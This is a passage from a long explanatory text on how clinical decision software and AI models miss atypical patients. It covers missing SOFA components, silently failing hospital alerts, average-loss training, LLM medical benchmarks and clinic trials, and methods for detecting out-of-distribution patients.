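Al-Azzam, Al-Azzam and colleagues (2026) warn of this error in *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis*. They studied 183 adults in intensive care in Jordan with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that occurs when the body has too little insulin. Their modified SOFA score counted unmeasured components as zero. Platelet counts were available for 81.4% of the patients and bilirubin for 63.4%, and they conclude that the scores probably understate how badly the patients' organs were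 working. The median total score was 2, which is also the number of points a patient with the woman's bilirubin would have lost if it had not been tested. They could not measure how often patients lost points this way, because that would have required the missing results.

The assumption that missing values are normal is now moving from research into hospital software. SOFA-2, a revision published in 2025, is suited to automatic calculation in electronic records, according to *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*. It also comes with standard rules for missing data, one of which allows users to assume that an absent coma score is normal, according to *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*. Automatic calculation can produce a total that hides the missing value, which a doctor would see when adding up the points by hand.

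Testing such software against human scorers may not test the assumption that missing values are normal. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* compared an algorithm's scores with those intensive care specialists gave by hand for 300 patient-days. The researchers filled in no missing values for this comparison, but when they later studied deaths, they carried the last value forward for up to 24 hours and after that assumed the organ was normal.

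### Why assuming normal can still work best

A large Swedish study favours assuming that missing values are normal. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, calculated both versions of the score for 29,820 admissions to four intensive care units in Stockholm. On the first day, the liver component was missing in 27.7% of admissions and the clotting component in 14.2%. They treated missing components as normal on day 1 and carried the last value forward on later days.

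They then repeated the analysis with multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the patient's other data and combines the results. This is generally more careful than entering a zero, but it reduced both scores' discrimination, their ability to rank patients who died above those who survived. The reduction was larger for SOFA-2 than for the original score.

The likely reason is that doctors choose whom to test. *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* scored a missing bilirubin as zero because doctors normally order the test when they suspect liver trouble, so a missing test suggests that they saw no sign of it. The researchers did not make this assumption for the other organs, and excluded patients who were missing those values. The American data also fit this explanation, since 4.5% of patients who lacked at least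 one required value died in intensive care, compared with 17% of patients with complete data. Standard multiple imputation estimates missing values from patients who had the test. If doctors skipped the test for other patients because they looked well, and the data do not capture that impression, the estimates will be too abnormal.

Treating a missing result as normal does not help a patient whose liver is failing unnoticed. Suppose that 1,000 patients have no bilirubin result and 50 of them have a failing liver. Assuming that all 1,000 are normal is right for 950 patients but misses all 50 with liver failure. Assigning liver failure to 50 patients at random would, on average, identify two or three of them, mislabel about 47 healthy patients, and be right for only about 905 overall. Imputation can beat random guessing when other measurements point to the liver, but it cannot identify a patient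 whose only abnormal value is the unmeasured one.

Discrimination hardly changes when a method misplaces a few patients. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. In Stockholm, 4,276 patients died within 30 days, so each death accounts for 1/4,276 of the comparisons. Suppose that missing values moved 40 of those patients from above 90% of the survivors to above only 50%. The AUROC would fall by

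40 × (0.9 − 0.5) / 4,276 ≈ 0.004.

On day 1, the AUROC was 0.81 for SOFA-2 and 0.80 for the original score, so even 40 badly misplaced deaths would lower the AUROC by less than half the difference between the two versions. The Stockholm result is a good reason to assume normal values when comparing intensive care units or predicting how many patients will die. It is much weaker support for doing so in a treatment rule, which acts on one patient at a time.

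Missing data can also distort comparisons between scores. *SOFA-2 reclassification* (Kuzukıran Kocataş, 2026) objects that a large study of how patients' scores change under SOFA-2 had different data available for the two versions of the score. The respiratory data were missing in 30.2% of admissions. Some patients' scores may therefore have risen or fallen because a value was available for one version but not the other.

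#### When normal is not a reasonable guess

An assumption about a missing value need not apply to every patient. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues based their main analysis on the 14,848 patients with complete measurements, 10% of the total. To test whether this choice affected their results, they added patients who were missing one measurement and filled the gap with a random value from the normal range. They left out 5,796 patients who were on a ventilator but had no usable oxygen measurement, because they did not consider it clinically defensible to assume that these patients had normal oxygenation.

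The same blank was therefore filled in for a patient breathing unaided but left empty for a patient on a ventilator. Software can follow the same principle by checking whether anything else on record makes "normal" implausible. But this check is another rule, and it works only for combinations that someone has thought of. It would not have helped the woman with pneumonia, because nothing else in her record suggested a liver problem.

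Researchers can exclude a patient with a missing value from their analysis, but a hospital still has to treat that patient. The hospital can measure the value or find a substitute. For example, SOFA-2 allows oxygen saturation from a fingertip sensor to replace the blood test, so the lung score is based on a measurement instead of an assumption.

### Rules that fail silently

Software can also lose a fact even when the patient's record is complete. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

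The first involved amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that often damages the thyroid. An alert suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. For patients who started the drug after that, the rule searched for code 40, did not find it, and treated them as not taking amiodarone.

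The failure was hard to see. The alert never fired in a patient's first year on the drug, so the change had no effect for a year. After that, the total number of alerts fell only slowly, because existing patients kept the old code and continued to trigger alerts until they stopped the drug and new patients replaced them. In February 2013, one of the researchers used this alert to demonstrate the system to outsiders, and it failed to fire for several test patients. The hospital fixed the alert the next day.

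The team then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. An alert for lead testing in two-year-olds had slowed and then stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, although Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. The official change log showed no edit to the rule since 2006, and a second, automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. The tapes showed that someone, apparently by accident, had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without saying which values should match. The software evaluated these unfinished conditions as false, so the alert could not fire for any child. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

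The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade that should not have affected reminders caused them to appear for the wrong patients, and a healthy two-month-old boy's record filled with suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears. In the other, after a server restart, an outside drug classification service began reporting that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet classes, which include aspirin and other drugs that help prevent clots. An alert for patients with coronary artery disease then recommended starting an antiplatelet drug in patients who were already taking one.

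| Alert | How long the fault lasted | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | 3 years and 3 months | 9,774 alerts missed | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missed | From graphs, after the alert had resumed |
| All reminders, after an upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained at once |
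| Antiplatelet drug for coronary artery disease | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once |

The researchers estimated the effects by comparing actual alert counts with counts projected from normal periods. The same alert can fire several times for one patient, so the number of patients affected is smaller than the number of alerts.

In both the amiodarone and the antiplatelet cases, the software failed to recognise a drug that the patient was taking, but the results were opposite because the drug had a different role in each rule. Taking amiodarone was a prerequisite for the thyroid alert, so failing to recognise the drug stopped the alert. The antiplatelet alert had the justification that the patient was not taking an antiplatelet drug, so the same failure triggered the alert. The alert for Stone's carvedilol patient had the same form as the antiplatelet alert. Doctors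 can spot a false alert and complain about it, but they have little reason to notice that an alert is missing.

The hospital's experience was probably not unusual. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software in American hospitals. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. User reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the sites, ongoing testing at 9, and reviews of performance reports at 6. If most discoveries depend on complaints, silent failures are probably underreported. No respondent was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, so it cannot be used to estimate a national rate.

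Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including trouble with changed codes and software upgrades. A scoping review published in 2024 used their classification to sort malfunctions of rule-based systems described in the medical literature. It found 130 malfunctions in 28 articles and had to add three causes: organisational policy, hardware errors and data sources. Only 29 of the 130 descriptions (22%) mentioned the possible effect on patients. The reviewers searched for articles in April 2022, so the count leaves out later work such as *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025). The count also covers only malfunctions that hospitals noticed and published, so it does not reliably show how often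 alerts fail.

### What a clinician can conclude from silence

Prescribing software shows no alert when it has checked a prescription and found it safe, but also when it lacks a fact it needs, when the hospital has switched the check off, when nobody has written the rule, or when the rule is broken. A doctor who sees no alert may assume in all these cases that the prescription is safe. This can lead to an omission error, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared.

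Many hospitals in the Iwate survey lacked checks or had disabled them. Of 35 hospitals with alerts for doctors, 18 had a function that checks whether a patient's disease rules out a drug, but 6 of those had disabled it, leaving it running in 12, about a third. Working allergy checks for pharmacists were even less common. Of 33 hospitals with alerts for pharmacists, 12 had the function and 5 of those had disabled it, leaving 7 with a working check. Omoto and colleagues suggest that irrelevant alerts may have led hospitals to turn checks off. Only 8 of the 35 hospitals clearly stated in a manual what the doctors' alerts covered, so doctors often had nowhere to look this up.

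As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of prescriptions for a certain drug go to patients with a disease that makes the drug dangerous, and that a working check catches 90% of them. If there is no alert, the risk is about 0.1% if the check ran and still 1% if it didn't. A doctor who knows only that 12 in 35 hospitals run the check should put the risk at about 0.7% after seeing no alert. A doctor who assumes the check ran would underestimate that risk about sevenfold.

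A better display would show one of three results for each relevant check: checked with no problem found, not checked because a fact is missing, or not checked because the function is off or does not exist. For a penicillin order, "no allergies, patient asked today" would look different from "allergies unknown". Omoto and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that hospitals share which items the software checks at each step from prescribing to dispensing, but they did not test a display.

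A score with missing components could appear as a range. The woman with pneumonia has 1 point from four measured components, and each of the other two could add 0 to 4 points. Her score would read "1 to 9, bilirubin and platelets not measured". Her true score of 5 lies within that range, and the doctor can see which two tests would narrow it.

A broken rule is harder to expose because the software detects no error. With the old code in place, the amiodarone rule would have reported that it had run and found no need for a thyroid test. The display would have to include the reason, as in "no thyroid test needed: patient not taking amiodarone", so that a doctor who had just seen amiodarone on the drug list could spot the contradiction. But if the display gave a reason for every check on every order, doctors could easily miss that line among dozens of correct ones. Hospitals therefore also need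 monitoring that detects a fall in the number of alerts without relying on a doctor to notice.

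## Why trained models and language models favour the typical case

Staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital fixed the amiodarone alert the day after they noticed it had stopped working. A trained model has no single line to fix, because training sets its internal numbers using the records of thousands of past patients. This process favours patients who resemble many others, even if every record is complete.

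### How training on average error discounts rare patients

During training, the program compares the model's prediction for each past patient with what happened to that patient. It turns the mismatch into a number called the loss and adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. Toma and Yusupov (2026) point out in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that the output for a new patient is therefore a statistical expectation drawn from the training population. A subgroup that makes up 0.5% of that population has only 0.5% of the weight in the average.

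Suppose developers compare two models on 10,000 patients, of whom 50 are exceptions. Model A ignores the exceptions. Model B recognises most of them but makes slightly more mistakes with everyone else.

| | Errors among 9,950 typical patients | Errors among 50 exceptions | All errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 398 | 50 | 448 | 4.48% |
| Model B | 448 | 5 | 453 | 4.53% |

Training for the lowest average error selects model A, which makes 448 errors to model B's 453, even though A is wrong about all 50 exceptions and B about only 5. Correcting all 50 without adding other errors would lower A's average error by only half a percentage point. If an error on an exception counts 100 times as much as any other error, training selects model B instead, because A's weighted total is 398 + 50 × 100 = 5,398 and B's is 448 + 5 × 100 = 948.

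The same thing happens when a model predicts a probability. A common measure of its error is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose 5% of typical patients die, compared with 50% of a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of all patients. A model that gives each group its correct risk has an average loss of 0.201. A model that gives everybody the overall death rate of 5.2% has an average loss of 0.205. The second model understates the subgroup's risk almost tenfold, but its average loss is only 2% higher.

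Developers usually also add a penalty for complexity to stop the model from memorising coincidences in the training data. If distinguishing the subgroup adds more than about 0.004 to this penalty, the total training loss is lower without the distinction. The penalty is useful because many apparent patterns among a few dozen patients are coincidences, but it applies equally to a real and dangerous exception.

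*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) calls the disregard for consequences "insensitivity to impact". It cites a comparison between a skin cancer model and dermatologists, who over-diagnosed malignant moles when they were unsure. This lowered the doctors' measured accuracy but made them less likely to miss a cancer. The paper recommends training models to account for how harmful each kind of error is, as in the weighted comparison above. Developers can also train the model on extra copies of rare cases, but it then tends to over-diagnose the rare condition unless they correct for this later. Both methods require someone to have labelled the exceptions in the training data, so neither helps with unknown exceptions.

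### Subgroups that an overall score hides

Testing can also miss the problem, because test results are usually averages. Toma and Yusupov use the example of a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 95%. Suppose developers measured this on 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 40 of whom had an unusual form. If the model found 936 of the 960 ordinary cases and 14 of the 40 unusual ones, it found 950 of the 1,000, or 95%, but missed 65% of the unusual cases.

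Reporting results separately for each subgroup would expose this, if the data identify the subgroup. Developers can check age and sex because hospitals routinely record them, but they often have no label for an unusual form of a disease. Toma and Yusupov give two examples from other studies in which the researchers knew which groups to compare. Models for chest X-rays underdiagnosed disease in underserved populations. Bone models trained on patients of mixed ages produced many false positives on children's wrists, where the growth plates (areas of developing bone) make a normal X-ray look different from an adult's.

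Even a labelled subgroup may be too small to test. A test set of 2,000 patients contains about 10 from a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of patients. If the model is right about all 10, its true error rate in that subgroup could still be as high as 26%, by the 95% standard used earlier for deaths.

### The pneumonia model that counted asthma as protective

The best-known example of a dangerous pattern in a medical model involves patients with asthma, a group that was neither rare nor unlabelled. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home and admit those at high risk. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression,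 a simpler and older method. Another model learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the data, however, patients with both conditions died less often than other patients with pneumonia, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective.

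Suppose that pneumonia kills 15% of patients with asthma on ordinary care, 5% of them in intensive care, and 10% of everyone else. Because the hospitals put patients with asthma in intensive care, the recorded death rates are 5% for them and 10% for everyone else. A model trained on these data correctly predicts that patients with asthma will do well if doctors keep treating them as before. If a hospital used that prediction to send them home, they would lose intensive care and their risk of death would rise to 15% or more.

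Adding data from more patients at the same hospitals would not have corrected the model, because those with asthma would also have gone to intensive care. A standard validation would not have exposed the error either. The patients held back for testing had received the same care as those used for training, so a model that treated asthma as protective would score better on them than one that did not.

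The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients and recommended logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy. They could have removed the asthma pattern, but the network had learned from the same data as the readable rules and might contain other dangerous patterns that did not appear in those rules.

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an interpretable model trained on data from some 14,000 patients. For a patient whose probability of death is p, it has the form

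log(p/(1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(pairs of variables).

The model adds up separate terms, each a function that a doctor can view as a graph. It predicted deaths about as well as the best of the opaque methods. The graph for asthma made the old pattern of lower risk easy to see. Other graphs showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too had received faster or more intensive care. Doctors could remove or redraw any of these terms without retraining the model.

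Deleting one bad rule is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. An opaque model may still learn the asthma pattern when asthma is left out of the data, because it can use wheezing or an inhaler prescription instead. The asthma rule also stood out because it contradicted something every doctor knows. Doctors might mistake a false pattern about a laboratory value for a discovery if they had no firm expectation about that value. An interpretable model has a graph for each of its variables, but not for a condition that nobody recorded.

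A model trained on past treatment can also become out of date. Challen and colleagues note that a hospital can rewrite a rule on the day a drug warning appears, but a trained model has no data yet on patients treated under the new advice. For example, a dosing model trained on American records from before October 2025 would have learned largely from doctors who gave capecitabine without a DPYD test.

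### Familiar cases with an unfamiliar answer

An LLM first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, again by reducing its average error. That text contains far more recommendations to give beta blockers after a heart attack than explanations of why a particular patient should not take them. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems, so its answers may differ from the most common text. Researchers have to test how well it handles exceptions.

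Researchers can test whether a model favours the typical case by altering a familiar case so that the usual answer becomes wrong. For instance, a question could describe a textbook case of appendicitis but mention that the patient's appendix was removed years ago. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim et al., 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions built this way. The questions exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from noticing that a problem needs a different one. A small group of physicians averaged about 66%. The models tested included versions of OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini, and most answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, though such models do very well on medical licensing exams.

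Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a smaller change. They took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard exam benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. A model that had worked out the answer should notice that it was missing from the list. One that picked the option most often associated with the symptoms would choose a wrong one. Accuracy fell for all six models:

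| Model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 |

The last model's score fell from about 80% to 42%. No group of doctors took the altered test, so it is unclear how much human scores would have fallen. The models may also have avoided "None of the other answers" because it is seldom correct in exams. That might not affect their answers to a doctor's open questions, but it would still be a preference for what was usual in the training data.

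The two models with the smallest losses, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found that models failed at clinical inferences even when they had the relevant knowledge, which agrees with the altered-case tests. It also argued that making models larger would not be enough to fix this. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini count against that more pessimistic conclusion. If a different kind of training already shrinks the loss from 38 points to 9, results from 2025 are a poor basis for predicting what later models cannot do.

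Newer models have since replaced all those in the table. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) still describe a gap between strong results on specialty exams and weaker results on complex reasoning. They tested six leading models on a benchmark they built, which can generate new questions so that memorised answers are less useful. The clearest evidence on how 2026 models respond to altered cases comes from NOHARM, a larger benchmark that changed details that should have made no difference.

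### What language models leave out

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 cases from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and reworked them to protect patients' identities. They made ten variants of each case by adding or changing details, such as an item of medical history, that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (severely harmful to do) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). An error counted as severe only if all three gave the action the same extreme rating.

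The benchmark first appeared in 2025, and an update in 2026 covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. The systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the lowest rates among the clinical tools. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Every system did worse on the variants than on the original cases, so the advice changed with details that did not matter. In the 2025 tests, the models had often failed to change their advice in response to a relevant detail.

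In one case resembling the exceptions described earlier, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, with unstable blood pressure and a blue tinge to her skin. She wanted to continue, and her doctor asked whether she could. Guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction of that grade. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, proposed a slower infusion with drugs to dampen the reaction. That is the usual plan and is reasonable after a milder reaction, but it was wrong here because of the reaction's severity, which the doctor had included in the question.

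An omission is harder for doctors to notice than bad advice because, as with an incomplete drug list, nothing shows that an item is missing. Longer answers may help. General LLMs did better when asked for complete recommendations, though the clinical tools did worse.

These rates don't measure how many patients LLMs harm, because the cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the automatic grader often counted a step as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues also compared the models with a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model had a lower rate. The benchmark is also too small to measure rare failures. A model with no severe errors in 100 cases could still have a true rate of up to 3%, and the 1,000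 variants add little because they repeat the same clinical problems.

Some omissions may reflect how a developer trained a model to respond, since another model can supply the missing advice. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful omissions from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour safer for someone who will continue it), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five responses and Claude Opus averaged 0. Wu and colleagues also found that the overall score in their study was 2.6 percentage points higher when a model from a different company reviewed an answer than when the same model reviewed its own. This suggests that models from different companies make partly different errors.

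Doctors and models also make different errors. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases, some with AI and some without. They scored higher with AI but still below many of the models alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's.

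### Catching errors in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

The benchmark results don't show whether LLMs prevent errors in real clinics, where they can also catch exceptions that a hurried clinician overlooks. The largest early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), analysed 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care chain in Nairobi. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o read their notes in the background and showed green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could keep their decision.

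Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. But reviewers still found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last treatment rating was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red.

The clinics' safety reports include a death that the tool might have prevented and an exception that it missed. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. GPT-4o, running in the background for comparison, had produced several red alerts that nobody could see. In the group with the tool, a patient in the first trimester of pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage, and the tool did not suggest a safer one. In a few other reports,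 the tool could not have helped, mostly because nobody had entered the necessary facts.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees are co-authors. The reviewers also saw only the notes, which is a more basic problem. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Notes also leave out symptoms that the clinician never asked about.

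*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in two Nigerian clinics that avoids this problem. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient, received feedback from an LLM and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later rated both versions without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the number of infections and other conditions detected. The LLM's feedback improved when it received the symptoms that the physician had noted, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians', so missing facts did not explain most of it.

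A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and in 2.0% of 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes were better with the tool, as in the first study. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

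A result like this can hide a rare benefit as easily as a rare harm. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician named Njeri credits the tool with a diagnosis in a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A few such cases among thousands of visits would barely change the failure rate.

The same is true of deaths caused by bad advice. Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool. But the trial had only 4,693 patients, so the true rate of hospitalizations and deaths caused by the tool could still be about 6 in 10,000, close to the 8 deaths per 10,000 that DPYD testing might prevent. Agweyu and colleagues state that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect even a modest difference in rare events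 such as deaths.

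## Detecting a patient the system was not built for

Even a trial with thousands of patients can miss a rare harm, so software needs a way to recognise risky cases before it gives advice. One approach is to detect out-of-distribution patients, who are unlike those in the model's training data, and withhold the usual recommendation for them.

### Three warning signs

The most familiar warning sign is low confidence, where the model assigns two answers about the same probability. Suppose it gives a patient a 50% risk of death, and about half of the many similar patients in its training data died. The recorded facts do not distinguish those who died from those who lived. *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) calls this aleatory uncertainty. Data on more patients of the same kind would not reduce it, though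 better or additional measurements might.

A patient unlike any in the training data poses a different problem. The model's prediction for that patient is an extrapolation, whatever probability it gives. Meijerink and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty epistemic, and more data on similar patients would reduce it.

Missing or contradictory inputs are also a warning sign. A creatinine field may be empty, or a record may give an adult's weight as 7 kg. Software can find such problems with ordinary rules, but the check must run before missing values are filled in. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, replaced missing values with the average for that measurement, which is common practice. This moves a patient towards the centre of the training data, so someone with many missing results can look more typical than someone with a full set.

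### Why a model can be confident about unfamiliar patients

A model's confidence depends on how clearly a patient falls on one side of the boundary between two answers. It does not depend on whether earlier patients were anywhere near. For example, a simple model might estimate the risk of death p from the level x of lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen:

log(p/(1 − p)) = −4 + 0.5x

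Suppose that all the patients in the training data had lactate values between 1 and 10, and that the model gives a patient with a lactate of 4 a risk of 12%. If a nurse types 40 instead of 4.0, the log-odds become 16 and the predicted risk exceeds 99.999%. The formula extends the trend in a straight line beyond the training data, so the model's prediction is far more confident for the typing error than for any real patient.

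Neural networks have the same weakness, though their boundaries are more complicated. Ulmer and colleagues explain that a network divides the space of possible patients into regions, one for each answer, and that these regions can extend without limit into areas with no training data. The network's confidence is high far from the boundaries between regions, even where it had no patients to learn from.

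In one test of uncertainty measures, researchers multiplied one randomly chosen measurement in a patient's data by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. A useful measure should make the altered patients easier to detect as the values become more extreme. With most methods they became harder to detect, and the results were much worse than guessing.

A model can make the same mistake with real patients. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) trained a basic neural network to predict deaths in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care patients from a Boston hospital. They applied it to patients from eICU, a database that covers many American hospitals, and tried to identify these outsiders by the network's low confidence. The AUROC, here the probability that the network is less confident about a random outsider than about a random MIMIC-IV patient, was 0.13. Guessing would give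 0.5. The network was therefore more confident about the outsider in about 87% of such pairs. A transformer, a newer type of network, scored 0.66 in the same test, so the choice of model matters. However, a simple demonstration in the paper showed that transformers can be overconfident too.

### Measuring distance

A distance method measures how far a patient lies from earlier patients, without using the model's confidence. Mahalanobis distance, a widely used version, accounts for correlations between measurements.

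Suppose that the patients in the training data had an average blood pressure of 120/70. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 20 for the upper number and 10 for the lower, and the correlation r between the two was 0.8. Two new patients arrive, one with a pressure of 160/90 and the other with 160/50. The software first converts each reading into standard deviations from the average, which gives (2, 2) for the first patient and (2, −2) for the second. It then calculates the distance D from the two converted values z₁ and z₂:

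D² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2r·z₁·z₂)/(1 − r²)

For the first patient, D² is 1.6/0.36, so D is about 2.1. For the second, D² is 14.4/0.36, so D is about 6.3. Every reading is two standard deviations from the average, so checking each reading separately would not distinguish the two patients. The second patient is much more unusual because the two numbers normally move together. A gap that wide can occur when a heart valve leaks.

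The last step is to choose a cut-off, such as the distance that only 1% of a separate group of ordinary patients exceed, and flag anyone beyond it.

One odd value is hard to detect among many measurements. Ulmer and colleagues calculated 588 features for each patient. If these were independent and each followed a bell curve, D² would average 588 across ordinary patients, with a standard deviation of about 34. A single value five standard deviations from its average would add only 25. A patient whose one abnormal result makes the usual drug dangerous could therefore have a D² within the ordinary range.

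Another way to measure how unusual a patient is uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. Because the network was trained on ordinary patients, it should reconstruct their data well and unusual patients' data badly, so the software uses the reconstruction error as the measure.

### Measuring disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Meijerink and colleagues built one from five neural networks. Each started from different random values and was trained on the same patients in a different order. For a new patient, the ensemble averages the five predictions.

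The spread of the predictions adds information that the average hides:

| | Five predicted risks of death | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% | 50% |
| Patient B | 5%, 30%, 45%, 80%, 90% | 50% |

The networks all give patient A roughly even odds, which suggests a familiar but uncertain case. Their predictions for patient B differ, probably because the training data did not determine what to predict for such a patient. Meijerink and colleagues measured uncertainty from the average prediction alone, which would rate A and B as equally uncertain. Ulmer and colleagues also tried measures based on the spread of the predictions.

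Measuring the spread of several models' predictions doesn't solve overconfidence, because networks trained on the same patients can extend the same trend beyond their data. If five models all learned that risk rises with lactate, all five would predict almost certain death at a value of 40, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. Ulmer and colleagues argue that combining models mostly widens the uncertain zone around the decision boundary, without covering all the regions beyond it that have no training data.

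This fits the earlier results of Meijerink and colleagues. Among ordinary test patients, the ensemble was the best method for identifying predictions that were likely to be wrong. It did poorly at flagging patients from groups left out of training, which the autoencoder did better. A hospital that tested an ensemble only on ordinary patients would miss this problem.

### Tests on hospital records

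Ulmer and colleagues then tested a wider range of methods on realistic groups of patients. They used data from about 59,000 intensive care stays and trained models to predict deaths. Each time, they left one group out of training, such as patients with epilepsy, thyroid disorders or kidney failure, people of one sex or ethnicity, or emergency admissions. They then checked whether they could use the models' uncertainty to identify patients from the missing group.

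Almost none of the methods worked. In the Boston data, the methods reliably detected only newborns, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's. Autoencoders and a simpler method that estimates how common a patient's data are did better than the rest but still missed most groups.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the exercise three years later with 24 detection methods and newer types of network. The table shows the highest AUROC that any method reached:

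| Patients to detect | Models trained on eICU | Models trained on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other database | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| One measurement multiplied by 1,000 | 0.915 | 0.869 |
| One measurement multiplied by 10 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Patients from other intensive care units | – | 0.797 |
| Patients from other ethnic groups | 0.611 | – |
| Patients aged 70 or under, after training on older ones | 0.517 | 0.570 |

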